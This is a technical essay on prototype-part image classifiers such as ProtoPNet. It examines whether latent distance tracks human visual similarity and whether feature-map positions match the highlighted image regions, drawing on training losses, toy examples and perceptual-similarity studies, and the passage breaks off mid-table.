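# Latent distance, visual similarity and receptive fields in prototype-based image classifiers

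## How a prototype-part classifier works, and the two assumptions behind its explanations

A prototype-part classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes by comparing parts of a new image with parts of its training images. These comparisons also serve as the explanation. When the network assigns a photograph to the class "clay-coloured sparrow", the user sees pieces of that photograph, each beside the piece of a training photograph that it supposedly resembles. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, and tested it on images of birds and cars. Later models in the family keep most of its design.

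These explanations depend on two assumptions about the numbers the network uses to describe image patches. The similarity assumption is that patches whose descriptions are close together look alike to people, and patches whose descriptions are far apart look different. The localisation assumption is that each description represents the image region shown to the user and little else.

### Reasoning from cases

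Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe case-based reasoning as solving a new problem with the known solutions of similar old ones. An ornithologist does this when she compares a bird's markings with those of species she already knows. The simplest computer version is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the few training images closest to the new one and assigns their most common label. It has to compute a large number of distances, and the nearest image may be atypical of its class and therefore a poor explanation. A prototype classifier instead learns a limited set of representative cases and compares new images only with those.

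Whole images can be hard to compare, though. A building may combine elements that resemble different architectural styles, so no single earlier building is the right comparison. Comparing individual parts avoids this problem, and it suits bird identification, where two species may have the same wing pattern but different heads.

Chen and colleagues compare their model, ProtoPNet, with two other ways of explaining an image classifier. Post hoc methods fit an explanation to a trained network, with no guarantee that the explanation matches the network's computation. Attention models show which regions influenced the decision, but not which past cases those regions resemble. ProtoPNet identifies both a region and a past case it resembles, and uses the comparison between them to classify the image.

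### A photograph of a sparrow goes through the network

Prototype-part classifiers are usually tested on CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species (Synced, *ProtoPNet recognizes birds and shows us how in real time*, 2019). Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird for their main experiments and resized them to 224 by 224 pixels.

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each convolutional layer slides a small window over its input and, at each position, multiplies the numbers in the window by a set of weights and adds up the products. The weights are the same at every position, so a set that gives a large sum at a dark-to-light edge does so wherever the edge lies. The output of each layer is the input to the next. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones respond to more complicated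 patterns, and the grid gets coarser through the network. Chen and colleagues took these layers from standard networks already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and added two small layers.

The result is the feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 positions with a list of numbers at each. Each list is a latent vector, called "latent" because it is internal to the network and is neither its input nor its output. It has 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on the version, and no single entry need mean anything that a person could name. If the grid is laid over the photograph, each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but this alignment alone does not show that the latent vector describes that square.

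A prototype is a vector of the same length that the network learns in training. ProtoPNet has ten for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 species. The official code, which a PyTorch forum user quotes in *Similarity or distance?*, gives each prototype 128 numbers and compares all 2,000 with every position of the 7 by 7 map, making 98,000 comparisons per photograph.

Each comparison yields a latent distance, which ProtoPNet converts into a similarity score that is high when the distance is small. The 49 scores for each prototype form a 7 by 7 activation map. The software enlarges this map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around its highest values. This box is the displayed region. To classify the photograph, the network keeps only the largest of each prototype's 49 scores. Every prototype therefore has a best match in every photograph, including the prototypes of the wrong species.

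Chen and colleagues introduce the architecture with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. A prototype from that species, which they identify as a head, scores 3.954. A head prototype from Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird, scores 1.447. For each class, the last layer multiplies all 2,000 scores by weights and adds up the results. The clay-coloured sparrow gets a class score of 27.895, while the other four classes in the diagram get between 4.738 and 5.662. A standard final step turns the class scores into probabilities.

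A second example, a red-bellied woodpecker, shows how the class total is calculated. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a prototype of its own species, and multiplying by a weight of 1.180 gives 7.669 points. The wing adds 4.950 points (4.392 times 1.127) and a third prototype adds 4.310. These three prototypes account for slightly more than half of the class total of 32.736, and prototypes not shown in the figure supply the rest. For the red-cockaded woodpecker, the rival class in the figure, the best three prototypes score between 1.9 and 2.5, and the total is 16.886. Readers can check the multiplications themselves, which is a large part of the model's appeal.

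### From distance to similarity score

Let d² be the squared Euclidean distance between a latent vector and a prototype: subtract the two lists entry by entry, square the differences and add them. The similarity score is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where the logarithm is the natural one and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when d² is zero. At zero distance the score takes its maximum, log(1/ε), which would be about 9.2 for an ε of 0.0001. At d² = 1 it has dropped to about 0.7, and from there it sinks slowly towards zero. The formula therefore separates near from very near, and hardly separates far from very far.

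Solving for the distance gives

d² = (1 − εeˢ) / (eˢ − 1).

For any ε of 0.0001 or less, the sparrow's score of 3.954 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0195, and the score of 1.447 to about 0.31. The woodpecker's head, which scores 6.499, is at a squared distance of roughly 0.0015. The last convolutional layer limits each entry of a latent vector to the range from 0 to 1, so with 128 entries the squared distance could approach 128. A squared distance of 0.0195 means a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 0.012 per entry, and 0.31 means about 0.05. On this scale, even the Brewer's sparrow prototype is close to the photograph of the other species. The network classifies by fine differences within a small region of latent space, and the formula does not specify the distance at which two patches stop looking alike to a person.

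In the reviews on the NeurIPS page for *This Looks Like That* (2019), a referee asked how Chen and colleagues had selected this distance and whether they had tried any other. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), ProtoPNet and ProtoPool use the logarithmic score, whereas the later models TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet use cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For vectors of length one, the two measures always give the same ranking, since d² equals 2 minus twice the cosine, but they can rank vectors differently when lengths differ. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, found that using an angular measure in the original ProtoPNet made training much less sensitive to the choice of settings. This makes training easier, but it doesn't show whether angles match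 what people see any better than distances do.

The rest of the design is the same whichever similarity measure a model uses. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) defines a ProtoPNet by three components: a backbone that produces the feature map, a prototype layer that takes the maximum of any chosen similarity measure over all positions, and a fully connected layer that turns those maxima into class probabilities. The two assumptions apply to the whole family of models.

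### Training, and the projection step

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat in a cycle.

In the first stage of training, stochastic gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, changing them in small steps to reduce errors on batches of training images. Besides penalising classification errors, the loss has one term that draws image patches towards prototypes of their own class and another that keeps them away from prototypes of other classes. The last layer's weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The images are labelled only by species, with no annotations showing where heads or wings are or which patches look alike.

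Then comes projection. After gradient descent a prototype is merely a point that has proved useful for classification, and it may coincide with the latent vector of no actual image. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent vector from any training image of its class:

pⱼ ← the z that minimises ‖z − pⱼ‖, over all positions in all training images of the class.

From here on, each prototype has one position in one training photograph as its source, so the software can illustrate the prototype with a piece of that photograph.

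Moving 2,000 prototypes could damage the classifier, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. If projection moves each prototype only a little compared with its distance from the image's closest latent vector, and some further conditions hold, then the correct class's score falls, and any other class's score rises, by at most m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much movement the conditions allow. A correct prediction stays correct if the top class leads by at least twice that amount. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is more than 13.8 points for any δ. Leads this large do occur, and the woodpecker above leads its rival by 15.85, but the guarantee covers only confident predictions. It also concerns only accuracy. A prototype can move to a patch that a person would describe quite differently without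 changing any prediction.

The final stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it lacks the marks of species B". Since the convolutional layers no longer change, each prototype still matches its source exactly.

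The finished networks scored between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent on cropped bird photographs, depending on the backbone. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without a prototype layer, and with two of the six backbones it was more accurate. Since the prototype layer reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, in these pre-2020 results, the case for using it depends on the quality of the explanations.

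### The earlier model, which could draw its prototypes

Some of the same researchers had already built a prototype network in which each prototype stands for a whole image (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*). It contains an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a latent vector and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that vector. To show a prototype, the researchers feed its vector to the decoder, which turns it into a picture.

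On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the encoder compresses 784 pixels into 40 numbers and the network learns 15 prototypes. The network classified 99.22 per cent of test digits correctly. It placed one handwritten 6 nearest to the three prototypes that decode to a 6, and clearly closer to one of them than to the other two. The decoded prototypes look like real digits because the training objective includes a term that keeps each prototype near some encoded training image. When Li and colleagues removed that term in a second experiment, on rendered pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images.

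This design gives the similarity assumption some support that ProtoPNet lacks. Li and colleagues argue that, as long as the decoder is continuous, two very close latent vectors should decode to similar-looking images. Continuity does guarantee this within some neighbourhood of a prototype, but it sets no minimum size for that neighbourhood. The guarantee also applies only to decoded images, which resemble the originals only as well as the autoencoder reconstructs them.

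The car experiment shows that a network can disregard a difference people see at once, such as that between a red car and a blue one. The task was to identify the angle from which a car is seen, and all eleven decoded prototypes came out in the same average colour. Li and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the network had learned to treat colour as unimportant for identifying the angle.

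In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues replaced the decoder with projection because the decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes from natural photographs. The pictures are much better, since they are now cut from real photographs. But a decoder generates its picture from the latent vector, while a cut-out shows what was in the source photograph near a certain position, including anything the network discarded in computing the latent vector.

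### The argument in four premises

An explanation from ProtoPNet amounts to an argument:

1. The network computes the class score from similarity scores.
2. Each prototype equals the latent vector of a patch in a real training image.
3. Latent closeness means visual similarity.
4. A position in the feature map means a region of the image.

Therefore this part of the new photograph looks like that part of the training photograph, and the network chose the class on that account.

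Premise 1 holds by construction because the weighted sum is the network's last computation. Premise 2 also holds by construction, provided the model includes the projection step, which sets each prototype equal to a latent vector from a training image. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, list several related models that omit this step, including ViT-NET and ProtoPFormer, usually because accuracy improves without it. In those models, the picture of a prototype shows part of a training image whose latent vector is only near the prototype.

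Chen and colleagues rely mainly on premises 1 and 2 when they call their model interpretable "in the sense that it has a transparent reasoning process". They write that the explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc", which is true of the scores, the weights and the sums. Extending that claim to the sentence "this looks like that" also requires the other two premises.

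Premise 3 is the similarity assumption. The formula guarantees that a high score means a small latent distance. Chen and colleagues infer from the small distance that some part of the photograph "has a similar concept" to the prototype's, but this inference is a hypothesis about what the network has learned. Even parts that share a concept may not look alike, since two wings can look nothing like each other. An early follow-up, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), treats high scores that conflict with human perception as especially in need of explanation.

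For premise 4, the localisation assumption, they write that a pattern in a patch of the convolutional output "will correspond to some prototypical image patch in the original pixel space". Their reason is that the activation map preserves the spatial layout of the feature map. That is true, but the assumption also requires the feature map to preserve the layout of the photograph, and the pixels that can influence one latent vector may extend far beyond the square beneath it. Carmichael and colleagues point out that the original paper does not justify its method of mapping positions to pixels, and that merely transposing the feature map would break the correspondence. Because the network takes the maximum over all 49 positions, swapping rows and columns just before the prototype layer changes no class score, but it moves every box off the diagonal to a different part of the photograph. The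 same 80 per cent accuracy is therefore possible whether the boxes are right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues offer evidence for both assumptions. They searched the dataset for the image patches closest to given prototypes. One prototype's closest patches all showed heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another's all showed yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They report that the nearest patches of a prototype generally share a concept, and that the exceptions are mostly background patches, which they can prune. A latent space unrelated to appearance would be unlikely to group albatross heads together. But the examples are few, Chen and colleagues judged them by eye, and they chose not to quantify how interpretable individual prototypes are.

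Rudin and colleagues defend such models more generally, arguing that even if a person cannot follow the whole path from pixels to features, they can still verify by looking that the network has extracted a particular concept. With ProtoPNet, however, the person looks at boxes, so this visual check on premise 3 works only where premise 4 holds. If a box marks the wrong region, two heads side by side are no evidence that the network compared heads, and two fragments may look different even though the network made a sensible match between regions outside them.

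## Latent distance: what training makes it measure

ProtoPNet learns only from species labels. Whether a small distance in its latent space corresponds to visual similarity therefore depends on what the training objective rewards and what the network's layers already respond to when training begins.

### The three terms of the objective

In the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues minimise

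CrsEnt + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are constants that set the weight of the last two terms.

CrsEnt, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct species, averaged over the training images. It falls when an image scores high against prototypes of its own species and low against the rest. All ten prototypes of a species add to its score, so the score is highest when the image contains a close match for every one of them, even a prototype of a body part that the photograph doesn't show.

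Clst is the cluster cost. For each image i with latent vectors z,

Clstᵢ = the minimum of ‖z − p‖² over all z in the image and all prototypes p of its own class,

and the cost is the average over images. An image has 49 latent vectors and its class has ten prototypes, which makes 490 pairs. Only the closest pair counts, so this term pulls one patch and one prototype together and exerts no pull on the other 489 pairs. In one photograph the closest patch may be a head, and in the next a wing or a twig. The formula contains nothing that would make these patches the same body part, or make them look alike.

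Sep, the separation cost, has the same form with the opposite sign:

Sepᵢ = minus the minimum of ‖z − p‖² over all z in the image and all prototypes p of other classes.

The separation cost depends only on the closest of 97,510 pairs of an image patch and a prototype from another class. Training increases this smallest distance, and every other pair is at least as far apart, so the cost constrains all 49 patches of the image. The cluster cost, by contrast, can be low when only one patch is close to a prototype of the image's own class.

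Chen and colleagues write that the two costs "shape the latent space into a semantically meaningful clustering structure". *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the original paper, makes the more modest claim that the extra loss terms in this family of models generally encourage a latent space that is well clustered by class, and the formulas support this more modest claim.

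Later versions of the cluster cost still depend on class. *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) For Explainable Image Classification Via Prototypes* (2024) replaces the single smallest distance with the mean of the few smallest, for example three. The cost then pulls more patches toward the prototype, but they can still come from anywhere in the image. Researchers have to measure separately whether a prototype keeps to one body part. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines a consistency score under which a prototype is consistent if it lands on the same annotated part in at least a set fraction of its class's test images.

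### A leaf that passes for a head

An invented example shows how much the training objective leaves undetermined. Suppose latent vectors have two entries, and two species, A and B, have one prototype each. Every photograph of species A contains a certain leaf, and no photograph of species B does. Projection has set A's prototype to the latent vector of the head in photograph 1, (0.6, 0.5), and B's prototype to that of the head in photograph 3, (0.1, 0.5).

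| Patch | Latent vector | d² to A's prototype | d² to B's prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 (A), head | (0.6, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Photograph 1 (A), leaf | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Photograph 2 (A), head | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Photograph 2 (A), leaf | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Photograph 3 (B), head | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Photograph 3 (B), branch | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.26 | 0.01 |

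In photograph 2, the leaf is closer to the "head" prototype in latent space than the bird's head is. With ε at 0.0001, the leaf's similarity score is 4.61 and the head's is 2.49. The network classifies the photograph correctly, with a probability of 98.9 per cent, but the user sees a leaf beside a head with a high similarity score.

The cluster cost is (0 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.003, and the separation cost is about −0.253. If we exchange the two vectors of photograph 2, so that its head lies at (0.6, 0.4) and its leaf at (0.9, 0.5), the explanation becomes sensible because it pairs a head with a head, but both costs and the cross-entropy do not change. Each term takes a minimum or a maximum over positions, so it depends on which vectors an image contains, not on which part of the bird each vector came from.

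Further training would not directly correct the mismatch. The cluster cost can still fall by 0.003, and the most direct way to lower it is to move the leaf's latent vector the rest of the way to the prototype. The cost does not act directly on the head in photograph 2, whose latent vector may still shift as the shared weights change.

The example works only if the leaf does not appear behind species B. If it did, the separation cost would penalize a B patch at a squared distance of 0.01 from A's prototype, and training would push the two apart. The risk is therefore greatest when a background appears with only one species, as might happen with a bird that people photograph in a single habitat. The example shows that a low loss is no evidence against this behavior, but it does not show how often trained networks behave this way.

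### One prototype for a sun and a dog

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues describe a case in which the definition of a class makes the confusion more likely. They relabelled clip-art scenes of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A person would want one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. *PIP-Net* argues that ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both, especially if it has few prototypes, because its losses treat images of one class as sharing the same prototypes.

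The training objective supports this claim. If the network maps suns and dogs to the same latent vector and puts a prototype there, every image of the class contains a perfect match, so the cluster cost is zero. The separation cost doesn't penalise the merger, because the other class has neither object. Even with two prototypes, cross-entropy mildly favours the merger on this toy problem, because it rewards a larger total score. If suns and dogs have separate prototypes, a picture that contains only a sun gets the maximum score of about 9.2 from the sun prototype and much less from the dog prototype. If both prototypes are at the merged point, the same picture gets a total of 18.4.

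Projection then gives the merged prototype a picture of only one object. If that picture shows a sun, the explanation for a new image with a dog will be that the dog looks like the sun.

Similar mergers occur in photographs of birds. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a model whose prototypes can be split after training. It shows one prototype that responds to both heads and wings, and a split that correctly separates the two. Splitting ten such prototypes left the model's accuracy unchanged, as expected if accuracy had never depended on keeping the parts separate.

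### What Theorem 2.1 guarantees

Theorem 2.1 is the result by which Chen and colleagues limit the damage from projection to m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points per class. Take a correctly classified image. Let b be a prototype before projection, a the same prototype afterwards, and z the image's latent vector nearest to b. The theorem has four conditions:

- z is also the image's nearest latent vector to a.
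- For some δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ (√(1 + δ) − 1)‖z − b‖ and ‖z − b‖ ≤ √(1 − δ), and each prototype of another class satisfies ‖a − b‖ ≤ θ‖z − b‖ − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ).
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′.
- The last layer's weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 elsewhere.

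For the correct class, the second condition limits the move to lengthening d by a factor of at most √(1 + δ), so the denominator of the similarity formula, d² + ε, grows by a factor of at most 1 + δ. The numerator, d² + 1, starts at no more than 2 − δ and cannot drop below 1, so it shrinks by a factor of at most 2 − δ. The product of these two factors in the bound lies between 2 and 2.25. Each prototype can therefore lower the class score by at most 0.69 to 0.81 points, depending on δ, and ten prototypes can lower it by at most 6.9 to 8.1, which is half the lead that a prediction needs to be safe.

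The permitted moves are short. Whatever the value of δ, a prototype of a wrong class may move by at most about a fifth of its distance from the image's nearest vector. A prototype of the correct class may move less the closer the match is. With δ at 0.5 and a squared distance of 0.0195, as for the sparrow's head in the earlier example, the limit is about 0.03.

The theorem's fourth condition requires weights of 0 where Chen and colleagues train with −0.5, but this makes no difference in the first training cycle. With −0.5, each class's score equals 1.5 times the total from its own prototypes, minus an amount that is the same for all classes. Every lead and the required lead therefore grow by half, and the ranking of the classes doesn't change. In later cycles the last layer may have other weights, in which case the theorem as stated no longer covers the network.

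None of the four conditions refers to pixels. Suppose gradient descent had left species A's prototype at (0.6, 0.46) in the example with the leaf. Projection would move the prototype by 0.04, onto the head. If the prototype had been at (0.6, 0.44), projection would also move it by 0.04, but onto the leaf. The theorem depends on the length of the move, which is the same in both cases. Yet the user would see a head in the first case and a leaf in the second.

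### Why the clusters may still be coherent

The objective permits incoherent clusters, but training in small steps doesn't reach every permitted solution equally easily. The network starts with filters pretrained on ImageNet, so two photographs of the same wing stripe probably begin with similar latent vectors, and a leaf and a head with different ones. Gradient descent can reduce the cluster cost by tightening an existing group or by pulling unlike patches together, and tightening a group usually requires less change to the weights.

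Weight sharing across positions also helps, because identical patches with identical surroundings get identical latent vectors, although the edge of the image can disturb this. Small changes in the pixels produce small changes in the vector, provided the network isn't too sensitive. Birds of one species share markings that other species lack, and matching a prototype to such a marking is an easy way to satisfy both the cluster and separation costs. Chen and colleagues also argue that a concept that appears in other classes would incur a penalty, so prototypes should settle on what is characteristic of their own class.

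These are good reasons to expect some coherence, but weight sharing makes patches that look the same lie close together, while an explanation needs patches that lie close together to look the same. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues observe in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* that the encoder typically isn't injective, meaning that different inputs can share one latent point. For ProtoPNet this is unavoidable. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers and a feature map with 128 entries per position has 6,272, and no continuous function can map the first space into the second without merging some inputs. Whether the merged inputs look alike to people depends on the particular trained network.

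The separation cost discourages prototypes of shared background, which supports the assumption. But it also pushes apart the heads of two sparrow species that most people could hardly distinguish, so a large latent distance between those heads reflects a difference in label more than a difference in looks.

### The nearest-neighbour examples

Chen and colleagues searched their latent space in both directions, from photographs to prototypes and from prototypes to patches. The three prototypes nearest to a test photograph of a Florida jay were all wings of that species, and each was most active on the jay's wing. For a cardinal, the three nearest were all heads. In the search from prototypes to patches, they found a third example besides the albatross heads and warbler wing stripes, a prototype whose nearest patches were all feet of a gull.

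Such examples prove that a network trained on species labels can form visually coherent groups, which the objective alone does not guarantee. They are much weaker evidence about the typical prototype. Even if Chen and colleagues had drawn their three prototypes at random from the 2,000, three successes out of three would be compatible, at the usual 5 per cent level, with a model in which only 37 per cent of prototypes are coherent. Willard and colleagues offer a better sample of eight prototypes, drawn at random from a model's 253, all of which are available for inspection. Eight successes would, by the same calculation, put the coherent share above roughly 69 per cent, but the researchers themselves judged the prototypes to be successes.

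A prototype's nearest patches in a whole dataset are also the easiest test of what it matches. When the network classifies a photograph, it uses the best match within that photograph, which may be much further from the prototype than those nearest patches are. A prototype could have ten albatross heads as its nearest neighbours and still match a patch of sea in another photograph.

Pruning does not catch every bad prototype either. It removes prototypes whose nearest patches come from mixed classes, so it would keep a prototype of the leaf that appears only with species A, because all its nearest patches come from A.

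In 2023, Nauta and colleagues ran a broader check on all the prototypes that a model uses. For each prototype, they took the ten images with the highest similarity scores and counted how often the same annotated body part fell within a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. For ProtoPNet, this "purity" averaged 0.44 on training images and 0.46 on test images, where 1 would mean the same part every time. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a prototype's nearest patches generally share a concept, if the concept is a body part. But purity doesn't measure visual similarity. A prototype for bright blue plumage may match a wing in one photograph and a back in another, and the two patches may look very similar. Purity also relies on the assumption that the 32-pixel patch marks the region the network used.

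Even a coherent row of patches doesn't show the reason for the match. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues argue that we can't tell from a single latent point whether a blue jay prototype represents the colour, shape or texture of the feathers.

### Does another distance function help?

Replacing the squared Euclidean distance, as many successors to ProtoPNet do, can change which patch wins. Take a prototype at (1, 0) and three patches:

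| Patch | Squared Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | **0.05** | 0.992 | 0.8 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | **1** | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 8 | 0.832 | **3** |

The best-matching patch depends on the measure. Unlike the cosine, the dot product grows with the length of the patch's vector, so a long vector can score highest even if it points well away from the prototype.

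TesNet (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*) uses the dot product. It projects each latent vector onto prototype vectors that training holds at length one, and takes the largest value over all positions. The scores are not cosines, which can't exceed 1; in one of the paper's examples, a goldfinch's wing scores 5.792. Surveys usually list TesNet under cosine similarity, and its training losses do use the cosine. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) calls the scores' dependence on length a drawback, because two latent vectors at the same angle to a prototype get different scores if their lengths differ.

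Critics make two main objections to Euclidean distance. Wang and colleagues argue that it implicitly assumes a Gaussian distribution around each prototype, which may not fit complex data. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) adds that in a space with many dimensions all points are far from one another, so the distance loses meaning. This second objection is weaker for a latent space that training has clustered than for scattered points, and ProtoPNet's close matches are very close. Soria and colleagues note that cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) violates the triangle inequality. For example, if three vectors lie at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.134 apart, but the outer two are 0.5 apart, which is more than the sum. Two patches near the same prototype may therefore be farther from each other than a user would expect. Using the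 angle itself as the distance restores the inequality.

The evidence for switching from Euclidean to cosine concerns accuracy. Willard and colleagues tuned both versions for the same computing time on six backbones. On every one, the first cosine settings they tried beat the best Euclidean model they found. TesNet's extra losses also affect accuracy. One of them, which makes the prototypes of a class perpendicular to one another, changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.7 percentage points. This loss is meant to give each prototype its own concept. It stops two prototypes from coinciding, but one prototype can still cover both a sun and a dog. TesNet's compactness loss keeps the structure of the cluster cost, with one patch and one prototype per image.

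Changing the measure can indirectly affect which appearances match. For instance, if the length of a latent vector increased with contrast, cosine similarity would match a faded wing stripe with a vivid one, while Euclidean distance might not. But all three measures take the same latent vectors as input, so if the convolutional layers give a leaf and a head the same vector, each measure scores the two identically.

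## Visual similarity: what people judge and how well network features predict it

Visual similarity is a matter of human perception, so researchers measure it by asking people to judge, for example, whether a leaf looks like a bird's head. The results depend partly on how the researchers ask.

The simplest way to measure visual similarity is to ask people to rate how alike two pictures look, for example from 1 to 20. People use such scales differently. Forced choice avoids that problem by showing a person a reference picture and two candidates and asking which candidate looks more like the reference. In an odd-one-out task, the person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. Researchers can also measure how often people confuse two pictures by showing them briefly and asking whether they were the same.

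Forced-choice and odd-one-out tasks measure only relative similarity. Someone who has to choose whether a leaf or a car tyre looks more like a head will choose one, even if neither looks like a head. But a prototype explanation implies that the matched patch does look like the prototype. Ratings and same-or-different tests come closer to testing that.

### Alike in what respect?

Two image patches can be alike in colour and texture, in shape, or in what they show. For example, a red wing and a red maple leaf share little but their colour, while a duck's foot and a robin's foot are the same body part but look quite different. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. Nobody can answer without knowing whether colour or shape counts, and the phrase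 "this looks like that" doesn't specify which.

The distinction affects what counts as a good explanation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares vision models with human judgements of coarse similarity, which mostly means being the same kind of thing, and of fine similarity in visual detail. It concludes that how interpretable a model's features are depends on whether they follow the categories people use, not on how faithfully they capture fine detail. Users may therefore be satisfied with an explanation that matches one head to another, even if the two look different. That preference is reasonable, but a model can match parts in this way without satisfying the similarity assumption.

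### Tversky's objection to distance

A mathematical distance obeys three rules. Nothing is closer to a point than the point itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human similarity judgements can break all three.

His evidence against symmetry includes an experiment with block letters. Thirty-two people saw two letters in quick succession on a noisy screen and said whether they were identical. They knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

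Tversky explained such results by treating each object as a set of features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A),

where A and B are the feature sets, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The first term rewards shared features, and the other two subtract features that only one object has. If people attend more to the object they are asking about than to the one they compare it with, α is larger than β, and a plain object is more similar to a prominent one than the reverse.

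Context also changes the judgements. Tversky showed fifty people a face with a neutral expression and asked which of three others was most like it. When the choices were one frowning and two smiling faces, 44 per cent picked the frowning face and 42 per cent picked a particular smiling one. Another fifty people saw the same two faces, but with a second frowning face in place of the second smiling one. Of these, 12 per cent picked the original frowning face and 80 per cent the smiling one. Tversky calls this a reversal. That overstates the result, since the frowning face had led by only 22 people to 21, but the smiling face's rise from 42 to 80 per cent is still large. His explanation is that people give more weight to features that help them sort the objects in front of them.

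The asymmetry matters little for comparing patches. The comparison in a prototype explanation always goes from the new patch to the prototype, so asymmetry cannot affect how patches rank against a single prototype. It could distort comparisons between prototypes if people see a likeness to a striking prototype more readily than to a plain one. Tversky accepts symmetry as a "useful approximation" in many contexts.

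Context is a more serious problem. A user might call a sparrow's head and a prototype a close match until she sees another species' prototype beside them, but the latent distance between the head and the first prototype stays the same. The network has also learned to weight the features that distinguish 200 species, while a user comparing two patches isn't thinking about all those species.

This objection applies more to a fixed distance than to distance in general. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites 1986 work by the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, which found that geometric models can match human judgements very well if the weights of the dimensions change with context.

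*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) built the contrast model into a trainable network layer. On a bird dataset, replacing the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with this layer raised accuracy from 36.0 to 44.9 per cent when the other layers stayed fixed. When the whole pretrained network was trained, the two versions reached 83.7 and 83.6 per cent. Prototype models also train their convolutional layers, so they may gain equally little accuracy from such a layer. These results do not show whether the layer's scores agree better with people's judgements.

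### Evidence from distorted patches

The strongest general evidence for the similarity assumption comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2018 study, which introduced the learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measure. They altered 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs in two ways each, for instance by blurring, adding noise, shifting colours or warping. People chose which altered version was closer to the original. The full collection contains about 484,000 of these choices.

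To get a distance from a network, Zhang and colleagues pass both patches through it and compare their feature maps at several layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕ𝓌 − ŷ₀ₗₕ𝓌)‖².

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the vectors of the two patches at layer l and position (h, w), scaled to length one. Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the map, and wₗ is a list of weights, one per vector entry. The distance is a sum over layers of the average difference between vectors at matching positions. With all weights at 1, it is equivalent to cosine distance.

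Five people judged each test item, and a measure earned credit equal to the share of them who agreed with its choice. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The figure for an untrained network comes from Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*

| Measure | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9 |
| AlexNet features | 68.9 |
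| SqueezeNet features | 68.6 |
| VGG features | 67.0 |
| Untrained network | 64.3 |
| FSIM, a hand-designed formula | 63.8 |
| Pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance | 63.2 |
| SSIM, a hand-designed formula | 63.1 |

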